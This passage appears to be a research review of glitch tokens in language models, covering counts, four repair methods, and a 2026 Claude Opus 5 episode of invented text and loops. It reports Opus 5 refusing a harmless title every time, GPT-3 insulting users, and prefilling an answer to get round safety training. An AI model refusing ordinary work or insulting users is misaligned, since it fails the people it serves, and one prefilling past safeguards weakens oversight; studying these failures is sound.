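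Glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models. This fits the idea that the model has no good continuation, but an average can hide exceptions. In 2023, text-davinci-003 gave "dist" a probability of 99.84% when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The entropy was only about 0.01 because the model was almost certain of the wrong answer. A search for high-entropy tokens could miss such a token.

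### Why the same vocabulary yields 556 or 22,026

Researchers have counted glitch tokens in Llama 3 or 3.1, at the same size and with the same 128,256 entries, in several ways.

| Count | What a token must do to qualify | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo (Llama 3) | stay below 1% probability in all three prompts | 556 of 2,540 tested |
| Wu and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | fail to be the first choice in all three prompts | 1,164 of 2,000 tested |
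| Tang and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | fail one request to repeat it | 11,733 of 128,256 |
| Tang and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | fail at repeating or spelling | 16,579 of 128,256 |
| Tang and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | fail at repeating, spelling or counting characters | 22,026 of 128,256 |

A token that gets a probability of 30% when another gets 40% fails the second test but easily passes the first. Land and Bartolo also tested only 2,540 candidates and Wu and colleagues only 2,000, while Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary. Differences between Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 may also contribute, but are unlikely to account for a fortyfold gap.

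Tang and colleagues found that, across ten models, 15% to 29% of the tokens they classed as glitch tokens failed only at counting characters. Dropping the counting test would remove about a fifth of the total, and dropping the spelling test as well would still leave 146,079 of 265,098. These two tests therefore explain only part of the difference from Land and Bartolo's counts. The rest probably comes from Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold, their limit on candidates and their use of three prompts, whereas Tang and colleagues counted a token as a glitch after a single failed request.

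The researchers argue that the counting failures aren't just a general weakness, since at least 80% of each vocabulary passes that test. But a token-specific failure can have causes other than a lack of training. Long strings and unusual punctuation are harder to count than "cat", however often the model has seen them. The researchers ran the check mainly to show that four repair methods rank in the same order under each definition, and they do.

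One of the tokens they found in Qwen3.8 is "rastructure", the end of the ordinary word "infrastructure". Qwen3.8 fails at least one of the three tasks with this fragment but passes all three with the full entry "Infrastructure". Like " practition" in GPT-2, "rastructure" is left over from merging. ChatGPT had similar trouble in 2023 with "bsite" and "ignty", which Rumbelow and Watkins listed among the merely confused tokens.

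### Glitch tokens in the models of 2025 and 2026

The latest counts come from the same tests by Tang and colleagues. The table shows the results under each definition for three models from 2026 and two older ones.

| Model | Fails at repeating | Fails at repeating or spelling | Fails any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.80%) | 23,706 (9.55%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 (8.29%) | 29,560 (11.28%) | 36,045 (13.75%) |
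| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 (8.95%) | 35,152 (13.41%) | 48,287 (18.42%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 11,126 (8.61%) | 15,984 (12.36%) | 20,426 (15.80%) |
| Mistral 7B | 3,058 (9.56%) | 4,400 (13.75%) | 6,240 (19.50%) |

Qwen3.8 has the lowest share of glitch tokens among the ten models and Mistral 7B the highest, but the newest models did not all do better than older ones. The smaller Gemma 4 model has about a third more glitch tokens than the larger one with the same vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has a similar gap, with 22,026 in the 8-billion-parameter version and 15,878 in the 70-billion-parameter one. A bigger model may be better at spelling and counting, so these counts don't measure how many of the tokens are under-trained. Nobody has published counts for Qwen3.8 or Gemma 4 using the 1% threshold, so they can't be compared directly with the models of 2024.

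These failures also occur outside the three tasks. The researchers sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and put them into questions about named things, sentences to copy and code. For 70.7% of the tokens, the model failed at least one of these tasks. But they give no figure for normal tokens for comparison, and copying a whole sentence exactly isn't always easy.

The evidence on closed models is patchier because outsiders can examine only their answers. Land and Bartolo gave several of them a list of invented passwords containing suspicious tokens and asked them to repeat each one unchanged on its own line. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of them wrong, and some then couldn't tell the original strings from their own incorrect copies. GPT-4o, which has a new vocabulary, also had trouble with some tokens, including one apparently from a Chinese advertisement for a lottery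 app. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 failed on some fragments from its older vocabulary, but the Claude 3 models copied them correctly.

Tang and colleagues cite two reports about later OpenAI models. They cite Lennart Finke's post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) for glitch tokens in GPT-5. OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss, so researchers can look for suspicious embeddings there and then try the strings on closed models. The other report is a user's bug report about GPT-6 repeating a token endlessly. This is weak evidence of an under-trained token because language models can get stuck in loops for many reasons. A post they cite about strange text from Claude Opus 5 is also weak evidence. The LessWrong list of anomalous tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1, from January 2025, is more direct evidence because its author tested individual tokens on those models.

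### Whether the excuses and insults still occur

Models from 2023 and 2024 still gave answers that sounded like excuses. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 responded that one string was empty and that another request contained no string, much as GPT-3 had answered "I can't hear you." When Land and Bartolo tried their passwords on Mistral's models, one reply warned that the second and third passwords were identical to the first, although all three were different. GPT-4o appeared to treat one rare Chinese character as a signal to stop writing, much as ChatGPT used to break off after an opening quotation mark.

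Outright refusals were rare in Li and colleagues' tests. Only GPT-4 refused, in at most 2.65% of its failures on any task. Their example involves a slur, which GPT-4 probably recognized and declined to repeat. But Li and colleagues ended their requests with the start of a cooperative answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string:", to get around the models' safety training. This probably prevented some excuses as well.

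Li and colleagues report one insult. They gave text-davinci-003 a string of question marks and hyphens at temperature 0, and it answered "You're a fucking idiot." Rumbelow and Watkins had recorded the same sentence from davinci-instruct-beta. None of the five classes is for insults, so the paper doesn't show how often they occurred.

The other tests could hardly have found any insults. Land and Bartolo's main test records only the probability of the expected token, and Wu and colleagues write the start of the model's answer themselves. Tang and colleagues let the models answer freely but mark each answer only as right or wrong, so any insults among the 265,098 failures would go unnoticed. The examples these researchers published are plain errors. Asked to repeat "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files", Llama 2 wrote "hello world". Another model, asked about "fortawesome", described a game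 about building forts instead of a library of icons.

Training on people's ratings has probably made insults less likely, because people rarely reward an assistant for them. Researchers could check this by saving Qwen3.8's full answers for the 29,451 tokens it fails on and sorting them by kind, as Li and colleagues did for the older models. Qwen3.8's weights are public, so this wouldn't require the company's help.

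## 2024 to 2026: repairing the tokens as a test of the explanation

If one token's untrained embedding causes a failure, changing only how the model receives that token should remove the failure. Researchers developed repairs for glitch tokens mainly to make models more reliable, but their results also test this prediction, some much better than others. Training a model on the correct answers can remove almost any mistake, so success with that method is weak evidence about the cause. The most informative repair would leave both the model and the text unchanged.

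### Adjusting the model's internal activations

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared how Llama 2 processes normal tokens and glitch tokens, which it can't repeat. They looked at activations, the numbers computed by the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately. The activations for the two kinds of token differed little in the early layers but much more from about layer 19 of 32. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the disturbance grows as it passes through the model. But a model also settles on its answer in the later layers, so some of the difference may be a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause.

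GlitchProber's repair pushes the activations back towards their usual values. The program takes a sample of normal tokens and finds the units that are active for more than 99% of them and those that are inactive for all of them. When a known glitch token appears in a prompt, it adds a set amount to the activations of the first group and divides those of the second by a set factor. In Llama 2 it does this in layers 19 to 28, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

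This repaired an average of 50.06% of the tokens in five models, from 37.60% in Mistral 7B to 62.58% in Llama 2. A simpler version that always added 1.5 and divided by 4 repaired 36.79%. The repair also lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%.

GlitchProber never gives the model the correct string, so when it repairs a token, enough information to write the string must already have reached the later layers. Many of these tokens therefore probably had embeddings with some usable content, as with " Skydragon", to which GPT-3 answered "Dragons".

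### Training a small add-on

Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, added a small set of trained weights to the later layers. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to adjust a large model cheaply. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the repaired model uses

*W*′ = *W* + λ*AB*,

where *A* and *B* are two narrow tables that contain far fewer numbers than *W*. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000, *W* has a million numbers, while *A* and *B* together have 8,000 at the width of four that Fan and colleagues chose. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other prompts go through the original model.

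Fan and colleagues trained *A* and *B* on requests to repeat glitch tokens, paired with the correct answers, and reported an average repair rate of 86.88% across five models. Further add-ons for spelling and length, tried only on Llama 2, had repair rates of 94.43% and 92.45%. These rates are high, but because the training included the answers, the add-on could simply learn what to write after each token. That would work for most other faults as well as for a faulty embedding.

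### Editing the token's embedding

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes a more direct test called GlitchEdit, which changes the glitch token's embedding without any training. Some of the same researchers later developed GlitchPatch and ran GlitchEdit again for comparison. In that version, GlitchEdit mixes the token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, trying shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If no mixture makes the model behave correctly, it leaves the embedding unchanged.

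In a made-up case where a glitch token's embedding is (0.2, 0.1) and its neighbours average (0.8, 0.5), an equal mixture is (0.5, 0.3). If the mixture consisted only of the neighbours, two glitch tokens with the same neighbours would get the same embedding, so the model could not repeat both. A successful mixture therefore probably keeps part of the original embedding and moves it to where the later layers can use it.

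When this repair works, the fault very likely involved the embedding. But in a model that uses the same embedding table for input and output, the edit also changes the token's score as a possible next word, so a successful repair doesn't show whether the problem was in reading the token or writing it.

### Cutting the same text differently

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues described in an October 2026 preprint, uses retokenization, which gives the model the same text cut into different tokens without changing its weights or activations. The model that mistook "fortawesome" for a game about building forts has a single token for that string. When the string is written as "fort awesome", it is split into normal tokens, and the model correctly describes the icon library.

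Adding a space changes both the text and the tokens, so this comparison alone can't show which change matters. The 2023 experiments that dropped the space before "SolidGoldMagikarp" had the same weakness. GlitchPatch changes only the tokens, replacing the single token for "fortawesome" with shorter ones that spell the same string. The model then describes the icon library. It had evidently already learned about the library, but the single token didn't lead it to that knowledge. The wrong answer it gave for the single token was still about forts, so the token's embedding seems to have carried some information about the start of the word.

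This method depends on the model being able to read text that has been split into tokens in an unusual way. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with the words split at random. On average, Qwen2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. When the text was split into single characters, the figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

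Base models did far worse. One, asked for a recipe, wrote about "haviin gauests at your hoome". Zheng and colleagues think both kinds of model interpret the unusual token splits as spelling mistakes. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model treats the request and the reply as separate turns and writes the reply normally.

### Why deleting merges damages ordinary words

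Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token makes the tokenizer split the string differently. In the invented forum, without merge 4, the model would receive " samz" as " sam" and "z". But " sam" is probably a glitch token too, because it is a leftover of merging. Deleting merge 3, which creates " sam", would also split " same", because the tokenizer builds that word from " sam" and "e". The model would then receive an ordinary word as " s", "am" and "e", a sequence it never saw in training.

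Tang and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3.8, where the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". When they deleted the merge that forms "rastructure", "Infrastructure" became three tokens and the model failed the tests on that word. Deleting the merges of all known glitch tokens repaired 40.73% of them in Qwen3.8 and 36.82% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it also broke 6.48% and 9.73% of the normal tokens. Because normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens, the overall share of failures rose from 11.86% to 12.74% in Qwen3.8 and from 17.17% to 18.91% in Llama 3.1.

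This damage is also evidence about the cause. The model began to fail on a word it had handled correctly, although the text and the weights had not changed. The deletions had taken most glitch tokens out of use, so the new pieces were mostly normal tokens. A failure can therefore depend on how the text is split into tokens, even when every token involved has had enough training.

### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

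GlitchPatch looks for a separate replacement for each glitch token without changing the tokenizer. It first lists the ways to spell the string with normal vocabulary entries. For " samz", the program rules out " samz" and " sam" as single tokens. If the model has learned "z" from other text, four spellings remain, because the start can be " s" or a space followed by "s", and the middle can be "am" or "a" followed by "m".

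Real tokens can have more than fifty. A quick estimate of how often each piece fails reduces the list to eight candidates, and the program tries these on twelve prompts about repeating, spelling and length. It scores each candidate as

*U* = *F*/12 − 2*R*/*m* − 0.02*d*/8.

Here *F* is the number of prompts the model failed before and now passes, *R* is the number it passed before and now fails, *m* is the number it passed before, and *d* is the number of extra tokens, at most eight. A candidate must score above 0.05.

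Suppose the model originally passes 4 of the 12 prompts. A cut into four tokens that fixes five of the failed prompts and breaks none scores 5/12 − 0 − 0.0075, or about 0.41. A cut into three tokens that fixes six but breaks one scores 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005, just below zero, so the program rejects it. A candidate must also pass three more tests, and the best candidate must then pass another four before the program stores it. The final evaluation uses different wording again.

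When a user sends a prompt, the tokenizer works as before. GlitchPatch then checks each token's number against its list and replaces only the listed ones, so a prompt with no listed tokens reaches the model unchanged. The forum's tokenizer would still use " sam" on the way to building " same", but the finished token is number 13, which isn't on the list.

That is why Tang and colleagues report that no normal token began to fail. This result follows from the design, so it would hold for any list of replacements. It doesn't cover prompts that mix glitch tokens with ordinary words, which Tang and colleagues tested separately. On 1,500 questions about the words around a repaired token, 6 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong.

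### The four repairs on ten models

Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on the ten open models in which they had counted glitch tokens. A token counted as repaired only if the model then passed all three of their tests on it. The figures in the last column are out of about 1.58 million normal tokens.

| Repair | What it changes | Mean repair rate | Lowest and highest | Normal tokens that began to fail |
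|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations in later layers | 24.63% | 12.35–36.19% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.39% | 50.77–66.37% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds weights that switch on for glitch tokens | 70.73% | 59.12–81.28% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens that spell the string | 85.10% | 80.50–91.04% | 0 |

GlitchPatch did best on every model, although its lead over GlitchCleaner was only 5.38 percentage points on GLM-4.7. Shorter tokens give the model new information about the spelling, which GlitchProber and GlitchEdit don't provide, so the ranking doesn't mean that tokenization is a more important cause than the embedding.

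GlitchPatch repaired 85% to 89% of the glitch tokens in three models, and much of this success comes from choosing carefully where to split each token. Splitting each token into the two pieces from its last merge repaired only 38% to 44%. Splitting it into single characters or bytes repaired 48% to 54%, even without a limit on length.

The repairs also helped with tasks that the researchers hadn't used to choose the cuts. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy across five models from 45.2% to 67.8% on questions about named things, copied sentences and code. In tests of both GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch, glitch tokens were also associated with a higher rate of unsafe answers, and that rate fell after repair.

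### Why GlitchCleaner did worse than in its own paper

Fan and colleagues reported a repair rate of 86.88% for GlitchCleaner, but Tang and colleagues measured 70.73% in their comparison on ten models. The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, because the rates for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which both papers tested, were 95.09% and 68.07%. The additional spelling and length tests don't seem to explain it either, because GlitchCleaner's mean rate was still 68.3% when Tang and colleagues considered only failures to repeat a string.

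The wording of the tests is a more likely reason. Fan and colleagues trained the add-on with the same request they had used to find the glitch tokens, and they describe no separate set of tokens or prompts for testing it. That request also included the start of the answer, "Here is the repeated string:". Tang and colleagues used a shorter request that left this out. An add-on trained on one wording may fail on another, but neither paper tests this directly.

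Other differences may contribute. Fan and colleagues excluded entries that no text can produce or that contain only part of a character, while Tang and colleagues tested whole vocabularies. The rate for GlitchProber, which doesn't learn from correct answers, also fell from about 50% to 24.63%, so the new tests may have been harder. Researchers promoting a rival method also have less reason to find the best settings for older ones.

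The earlier comparison between GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber was less direct. Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's rates from its paper, which reported 6,425 glitch tokens in Llama 2, whereas their own search found 4,743.

### What successful retokenization rules out

GlitchPatch turns a failure into a normal answer by changing only the token numbers. The text, the weights and the request stay the same. The failures it repairs therefore depended on the tokens and not on the meaning of the text, which also counts against the idea that the model was avoiding a particular name.

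The results of Zheng and colleagues strengthen this inference. Splitting ordinary text in an unusual way usually makes a model's answers slightly worse, but splitting a glitch token in a well-chosen way makes them much better. The improvement therefore isn't just a general effect of splitting words.

Tang and colleagues also tested GlitchPatch on running text. They measured how well each model predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token in a passage of about 200 tokens. These 32 tokens were the same with and without the repair, and the model didn't have to repeat, spell or count anything. GlitchPatch reduced the loss on them by an average of 3.8% across the ten models. The improvement was small, but it suggests that the original token had interfered with how the model processed the passage.

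The evidence is weaker for spelling and length. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, splitting words into single characters raised Llama 3.1's score for counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, although the words weren't chosen for being glitch tokens. Splitting can therefore help a model count letters even if the original token was well trained. Failures to repeat a string are a better test of the explanation, and GlitchPatch repaired 82.2% of those.

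Some apparent repairs may also be luck. The researchers classed a token as a glitch after one failed answer, but many of these tokens probably fail only some of the time. Only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens were dropped from the search because they failed all twelve selection prompts, although some of those prompts, such as whether a string's length is within a certain range, are easy to answer by guessing. Any small change to the prompt might therefore have turned a few failures into successes. The program runs extra tests before it stores a replacement, which reduces this problem. Rewording the requests while keeping the original tokens would show how much of it remains.

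About 15% of the glitch tokens stayed unrepaired. In Qwen3.8 the figure was 12.5%:

- 1,473 (5.0%) had no alternative cut, because they were single bytes or very short pieces.
- About 5.6% had alternatives, but none scored above the threshold.
- About 1.7% received a replacement and still failed the final test.
- The rest, about 0.2%, failed all twelve prompts at the start or had their replacement rejected by the last check.

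This method can't test tokens that have no alternative split, so they don't count for or against the explanation. The other unrepaired tokens are harder to interpret, because their pieces may have been poor too, or the model may have had trouble with the string however it was split. Having more alternatives helped, as the repair rate rose from 85.4% for tokens with one to three alternatives to 98.7% for those with more than fifty.

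Nobody has reported whether repair works better on tokens known to be under-trained. Land and Bartolo's measures could separate these from common tokens that merely fail a spelling or counting test. If a lack of training is the cause, retokenization should improve repetition much more for the under-trained tokens than for the common ones.

All ten models have public weights, and none of the repair studies counted insults, excuses or ominous remarks. Retokenization could test whether such replies disappear along with the token, but researchers can no longer try this on GPT-3, which produced the best-known ones. They could try it on the smallest GPT-2, which still produces lists of dragons and gods after " Leilan". However, that is a base model, and it might respond to an unusual split of the string with misspelled nonsense even if the original token caused the lists.

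## 2024 to 2026: similar oddities in which no token was under-trained

Retokenization can fix a failure only if the failure depends on how the tokenizer split the text. Several failures since 2024 looked much like those caused by glitch tokens. Models told irrelevant stories, made menacing remarks, refused requests or repeated themselves endlessly, but nothing suggests that the prompts contained a rare token. The best-documented case involves Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

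### A message with something missing

On 27 July, users of the social network X posted odd answers that Opus 5 had given to messages containing a row of dashes. Two days later another post introduced the phrase "see the below —", with nothing below it, and the discussion spread to Reddit and LessWrong. The model sometimes replied that no text had arrived, but often it wrote the missing text itself, as a story, a mathematical proof or a message that looked as if another user had typed it.

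The LessWrong user Hruss, who described the phrase in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), at first thought the model had revealed other people's prompts. The psychologist Luke Nicholls generated several hundred such answers and argues in *What Claude Saw Below* (2026) that a leak is extremely unlikely. The supposed users' messages were in Claude's own style, with expressions it often uses, such as "load-bearing". Many also mentioned Nicholls's family and research, which the Claude app had saved from earlier chats and which would not appear in a stranger's prompt.

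A model can write a convincing user message without a leak, because its training includes many such messages. *Magpie* (2024) uses this ability to produce training data. Chat software normally puts a marker before the user's text and further markers after it, to show where the model's reply begins. *Magpie* gives the model only the opening marker, and the model then writes a request like one a user might send.

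With Opus 5, the closing markers were presumably in place, since the software adds them automatically, but the model wrote as if the user were still typing. When Hruss and Nicholls asked about the invented text, its reply attributed the text to them. Hruss concluded that Opus 5 was acting like a base model and filling in an incomplete prompt.

### A day of tests

The blog Austin's Nerdy Things published the most systematic test in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026). The test used 649 calls to Claude Opus 5 on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and 720 on Anthropic's own service. One set of 72 calls on Bedrock compared short inputs and gave the model no other instructions.

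| Input | Mean length of answer, in tokens |
|---|---|
| "##" | 1,849 |
| Ten dashes | 1,399 |
| "---" | 1,326 |
| "___" | 666 |
| "===" | 464 |
| "***" | 254 |
| "...", "1.", ">" and several others | 84–223 |
| "--" | 96 |
| "-" | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

The first six inputs led to invented documents, and the others didn't. For "--", the model correctly replied that the message looked empty. The order within the first six means little, because answers to the same input varied so much in length. Ten identical calls with "---" produced answers of 17 to 4,867 tokens. If the 72 calls were spread evenly, each input had about five, so a single answer of 4,867 tokens would raise that input's mean by almost 1,000.

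The blog explains the first group as valid Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text in which "##" starts a heading and "---" draws a line across the page. That doesn't quite fit the table. In Markdown, ">" starts a quotation and "1." starts a numbered list, yet neither had any effect, while "===" had an effect even though it has no special meaning without a line of text above it. Writers use all six effective inputs to open or separate parts of a document. The phrase "see the below —" contains no Markdown, but it also signals that more text will follow.

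### Continuing from the user's last word

Some of the answers began in the middle of a word or clause. The server may have been leaking hidden markers into the conversation, or the model may have been continuing the user's text. In the blog's test of these explanations, the prompt was the beginning of a file header (the lines at the top of a file that list its properties), cut off after "layout: post". Answers came back beginning with "_id:", "_title:" or "_categories:", which turn the user's last word into "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories". This suggests the model was continuing the text, since stray server markers would not fit the user's last word so neatly.

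Unfinished text alone didn't cause this. In the blog's 12 runs with "The quick brown fo", the model always replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. But when a title inside a file header stopped at "The Carto", the model continued the header, though one answer restarted the title as "The Cartographer's Confession" instead of picking up at the exact letter.

In two runs, the model made the opposite mistake and treated its own text as the user's. In one, it invented a message from a user who was learning to make mooncakes for a grandmother. The message broke off at "Am I", and the model then tried to work out what the user had been about to ask and gave advice on the dough. Making the mistake in both directions suggests that the model had a general problem telling its own text from the user's.

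The remedy also suggests that the problem involves who is speaking. Developers can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. They can also turn on thinking, which lets the model reason in a separate text before it answers. The blog reports tests of several combinations of these settings on Anthropic's service, each with "---" as the user's message.

| System prompt | Thinking | Runs that produced a document |
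|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 7–10 of 12 |
| None | On | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | On | 1 of 12 |
| A line saying that a user is chatting through a messaging interface | Not specified | 0 of 24 |

With the last system prompt, the model asked for clarification in all 24 runs. The effect may not have gone completely, because a fault with a 10% chance of occurring in each run would be absent from all 24 about 8% of the time. But the fall from at least 7 in 12 is too large to be chance.

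This blog study took about three hours on a single day. Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis of its own failures, while the blogger mostly directed the work. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the findings and rejected two. The blogger published the raw answers, so others can count them again.

The blog's conclusion that ordinary chatbots are safe from the effect is too broad. Hruss and Nicholls both produced the effect in Claude's own app, which supplies a system prompt, although they used "see the below —" rather than bare dashes. The blog reported no tests of that phrase, so its remedy may work only for some triggers.

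Other users had mixed results. One commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* got invented text about 70% of the time. Another failed more than 30 times in the app but succeeded through Anthropic's developer service. A third compared accounts with the same subscription and concluded that some could not produce the effect, probably because of differences on Anthropic's side.

Nicholls could no longer reliably trigger the behaviour in Opus 5 after 2 August, although the previous model, Opus 4.8, still showed it. Anthropic may have fixed the newer model, but the company had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote.

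### Whether Opus 5 had met a glitch token

The triggers in Hruss's post are unlikely to contain under-trained tokens, although Tang and colleagues cite the post for glitch tokens in Opus 5. "See", "the" and "below" are among the most common words in English, and rows of dashes appear in a vast number of web pages and program files. Anthropic hasn't published the model's vocabulary, so outsiders can't check exactly which tokens it receives. But many different inputs had the same effect, and it would be a strange coincidence if each of them contained an under-trained token.

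The case also doesn't fit the behavioural definition of a glitch token, because the user either made no request or referred to a text that wasn't there.

### Recurring themes and ominous remarks

The invented documents were often about the same subjects. In the blog's tests, 14 of 160 early answers had a form of "cartograph" in the first line, and Nicholls separately got a story called "The Cartographer's Daughter". When the blog sent the unfinished title "# The Cartographer of", 10 of 12 completions contained a word for something absent or lost, such as "Vanished" or "Unwritten". The completions of "The Lighthouse Keeper of" contained no such words and were names of real places on the coast.

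A recurring theme is weak evidence that a token is under-trained, particularly when the prompt gives little other guidance on what to write. In 2023, " petertodd" seemed special because it prompted text with a consistent mood. But "cartographer", an ordinary word that Opus 5 uses without difficulty, also steered that model towards one mood.

Some of the answers were as ominous as those from GPT-3. Nicholls often added a marker that opens the model's reasoning, followed by the start of a sentence such as "The truth is" or "Anthropic is a". One continuation ended with "Let me eat you." Another described the model as conscious, and a different answer to the same prompt described it as an empty room.

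Mental illness and delusions were the most common subject. One possible reason is that Nicholls studies delusions associated with AI, and the app had saved notes on that work. But several commenters on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* got similar material, though none of them is known to work on the subject. One suspected it came from safety training, in which models practise responding to people in distress. Hruss thought people were also more likely to post disturbing answers than recipes. Nobody has counted the subjects in a complete set of answers from several accounts.

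Some users saw the darker passages as evidence that Opus 5 was unhappy. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several of these users in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), including one who argued that even if the model was only telling stories, other Claude models told different ones. Mowshowitz thought the difference deserved investigation, but he also warned that these prompts are not neutral. A popular one asked the model to put something "in your own words" and then began a letter to "Dario and Amanda", which most naturally continues as an appeal to people at Anthropic.

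### Refusals and endless repetition

Opus 5 also refused a harmless title for no obvious reason. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things sent "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" to Anthropic's service 12 times, and every answer ended in a refusal. That result alone might make a user suspect a glitch token, so the blog varied the parts of the prompt.

| Title | Refusals |
|---|---|
| "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" | 12 of 12 |
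| "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of Roads" | 7 of 12 |
| "# Maintenance Log 447:" | 4 of 12 |
| "# Survey Log 447: The Cartographer of" | 1 of 12 |
| "# Maintenance Log: The Cartographer of" | 0 of 12 |
| "# Maintenance Log 447: The Blacksmith of" | 0 of 12 |

No single word or number explains the refusals. "Cartographer" caused none when the title had no number, and "447" caused none when the title was about a blacksmith. In some refused runs, the service counted 45 to 70 tokens of output but showed the user almost nothing. This suggests a safety filter stopped the answer after the model had begun writing it. It is unknown why a filter would react to this combination.

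In another run, the model drafted a suitable reply to an empty message within about 1,500 characters, but then repeatedly wrote that it had finished. The words it repeated were all common ones, with "Done." on 27 lines, "Final." on 23 and "Answer." on 22. After more than 5,000 characters, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop and gave the reply it had drafted at the start.

The loop is a reason for caution about a bug report on GPT-6 that Tang and colleagues cite. A user posted the report in OpenAI's developer forum under the title *ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop*, and nobody has established the cause.

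### An emoji that doesn't exist

In 2025, users noticed that many chatbots insisted there was a seahorse emoji, although Unicode, the international standard for characters, has never included one. When users asked to see it, the chatbots often produced a fish, a horse or a shell, apologized and tried again, sometimes over and over. This looked much like GPT-3 writing a different string when asked to repeat one.

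Theia Vogel, a programmer, examined what the open model Llama 3.3 was about to write at each layer. Her analysis suggests that the model combines the ideas of a seahorse and an emoji, just as it would for an emoji that exists. The last step then has to choose from the real vocabulary, which has no match for the combination.

As a made-up example, suppose a model's hidden state is (1, 1, 1), where the three numbers stand for "emoji", "sea creature" and "horse". If the fish emoji has the output embedding (1, 1, 0) and the horse emoji has (1, 0, 1), each gets a score of 2. A seahorse emoji at (1, 1, 1) would score 3, but the vocabulary doesn't have one, so the model outputs a fish or a horse. That emoji then becomes part of the model's input, and since it isn't a seahorse, an apology becomes a likely continuation.

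### Gibberish from a faulty calculation

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to give nonsensical answers to ordinary questions. Some users said it was writing "Spanglish", according to Bathgate's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. OpenAI announced an investigation late that evening, by the clock on its status page, and reported normal operation about seven and a half hours later.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the responses to a change meant to improve the service. Some kernels, the small programs that run the model's calculations on graphics chips, gave incorrect results on certain arrangements of chips, so the model chose slightly wrong token numbers.

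Faults of this kind are more serious than the rounding differences that Thinking Machines studied. The faulty kernels produced sequences of words that made no sense, while the rounding differences only changed which of several reasonable continuations the model produced.

### Checks that separate these causes from under-training

An under-trained token should keep causing trouble when the instructions around it change, and splitting the same text into different tokens should often help. Opus 5 doesn't fit the first prediction well, because adding one line about a chat made it treat the same three dashes as an empty message. Anthropic could test the second prediction by giving the model "---" as three single-dash tokens. If the model still wrote documents, the single "---" token could not be the cause.

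When asked for a seahorse emoji, the model interprets the word "seahorse" correctly and can describe the animal. It fails only when it has to write a character that its vocabulary lacks, so more training on an existing token would not provide the emoji.

The February 2024 fault affected unrelated conversations at about the same time and ended when OpenAI corrected its software. An under-trained token would have caused trouble only in conversations that contained it, and the trouble would have continued the next day.

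The first step in investigating the GPT-6 loop would be to test whether the same token starts a loop in other prompts, and whether the loop stops when the tokenizer splits that string differently.

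## Whether the behaviour was evidence of a goal

GPT-3 and ChatGPT seemed to avoid certain strings, even when users asked again, and sometimes answered with excuses or insults. In *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that a lack of training explains this behaviour. Readers may instead infer that the models were hiding something or feeling hostile, because that would probably be true of a person who behaved this way. Rumbelow and Watkins also use some terms that better fit a model hiding something. They call the strings "unspeakable" and "forbidden tokens", and they list "I can't hear you" under "evasion".

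Every step of the argument that the models had a goal goes beyond what the researchers saw. They saw that a string was missing from an answer, and saying that the model "avoided" it assumes a purpose. ChatGPT made some of its substitutions reliably, but the insults came from davinci-instruct-beta, whose answers varied much more. The excuses and insults might just be likely lines of dialogue. Secrecy and hostility would also lead to different behaviour, because someone with a secret has a reason to seem ordinary, and a reply such as "You are a banana" attracts attention.

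It would also be strange for a model to hide these strings. Of the 141 entries on the published list, 24 are control characters, invisible codes such as the one that rang the bell on a teleprinter. Others are labels from online shops or runs of damaged text. The model gave one of the three published insults, "You're a nerd", when asked to repeat a string that the post can show only as the symbol for an unreadable character.

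### What a goal of avoidance would predict

Behaviour is goal-directed if it adapts to keep producing the same outcome when circumstances change. A person determined not to reveal a name will withhold it whether a questioner says it, spells it or writes it down, and will think of a new excuse if the old one stops working. A printer with a faulty cable also fails consistently, but it prints once someone replaces the cable.

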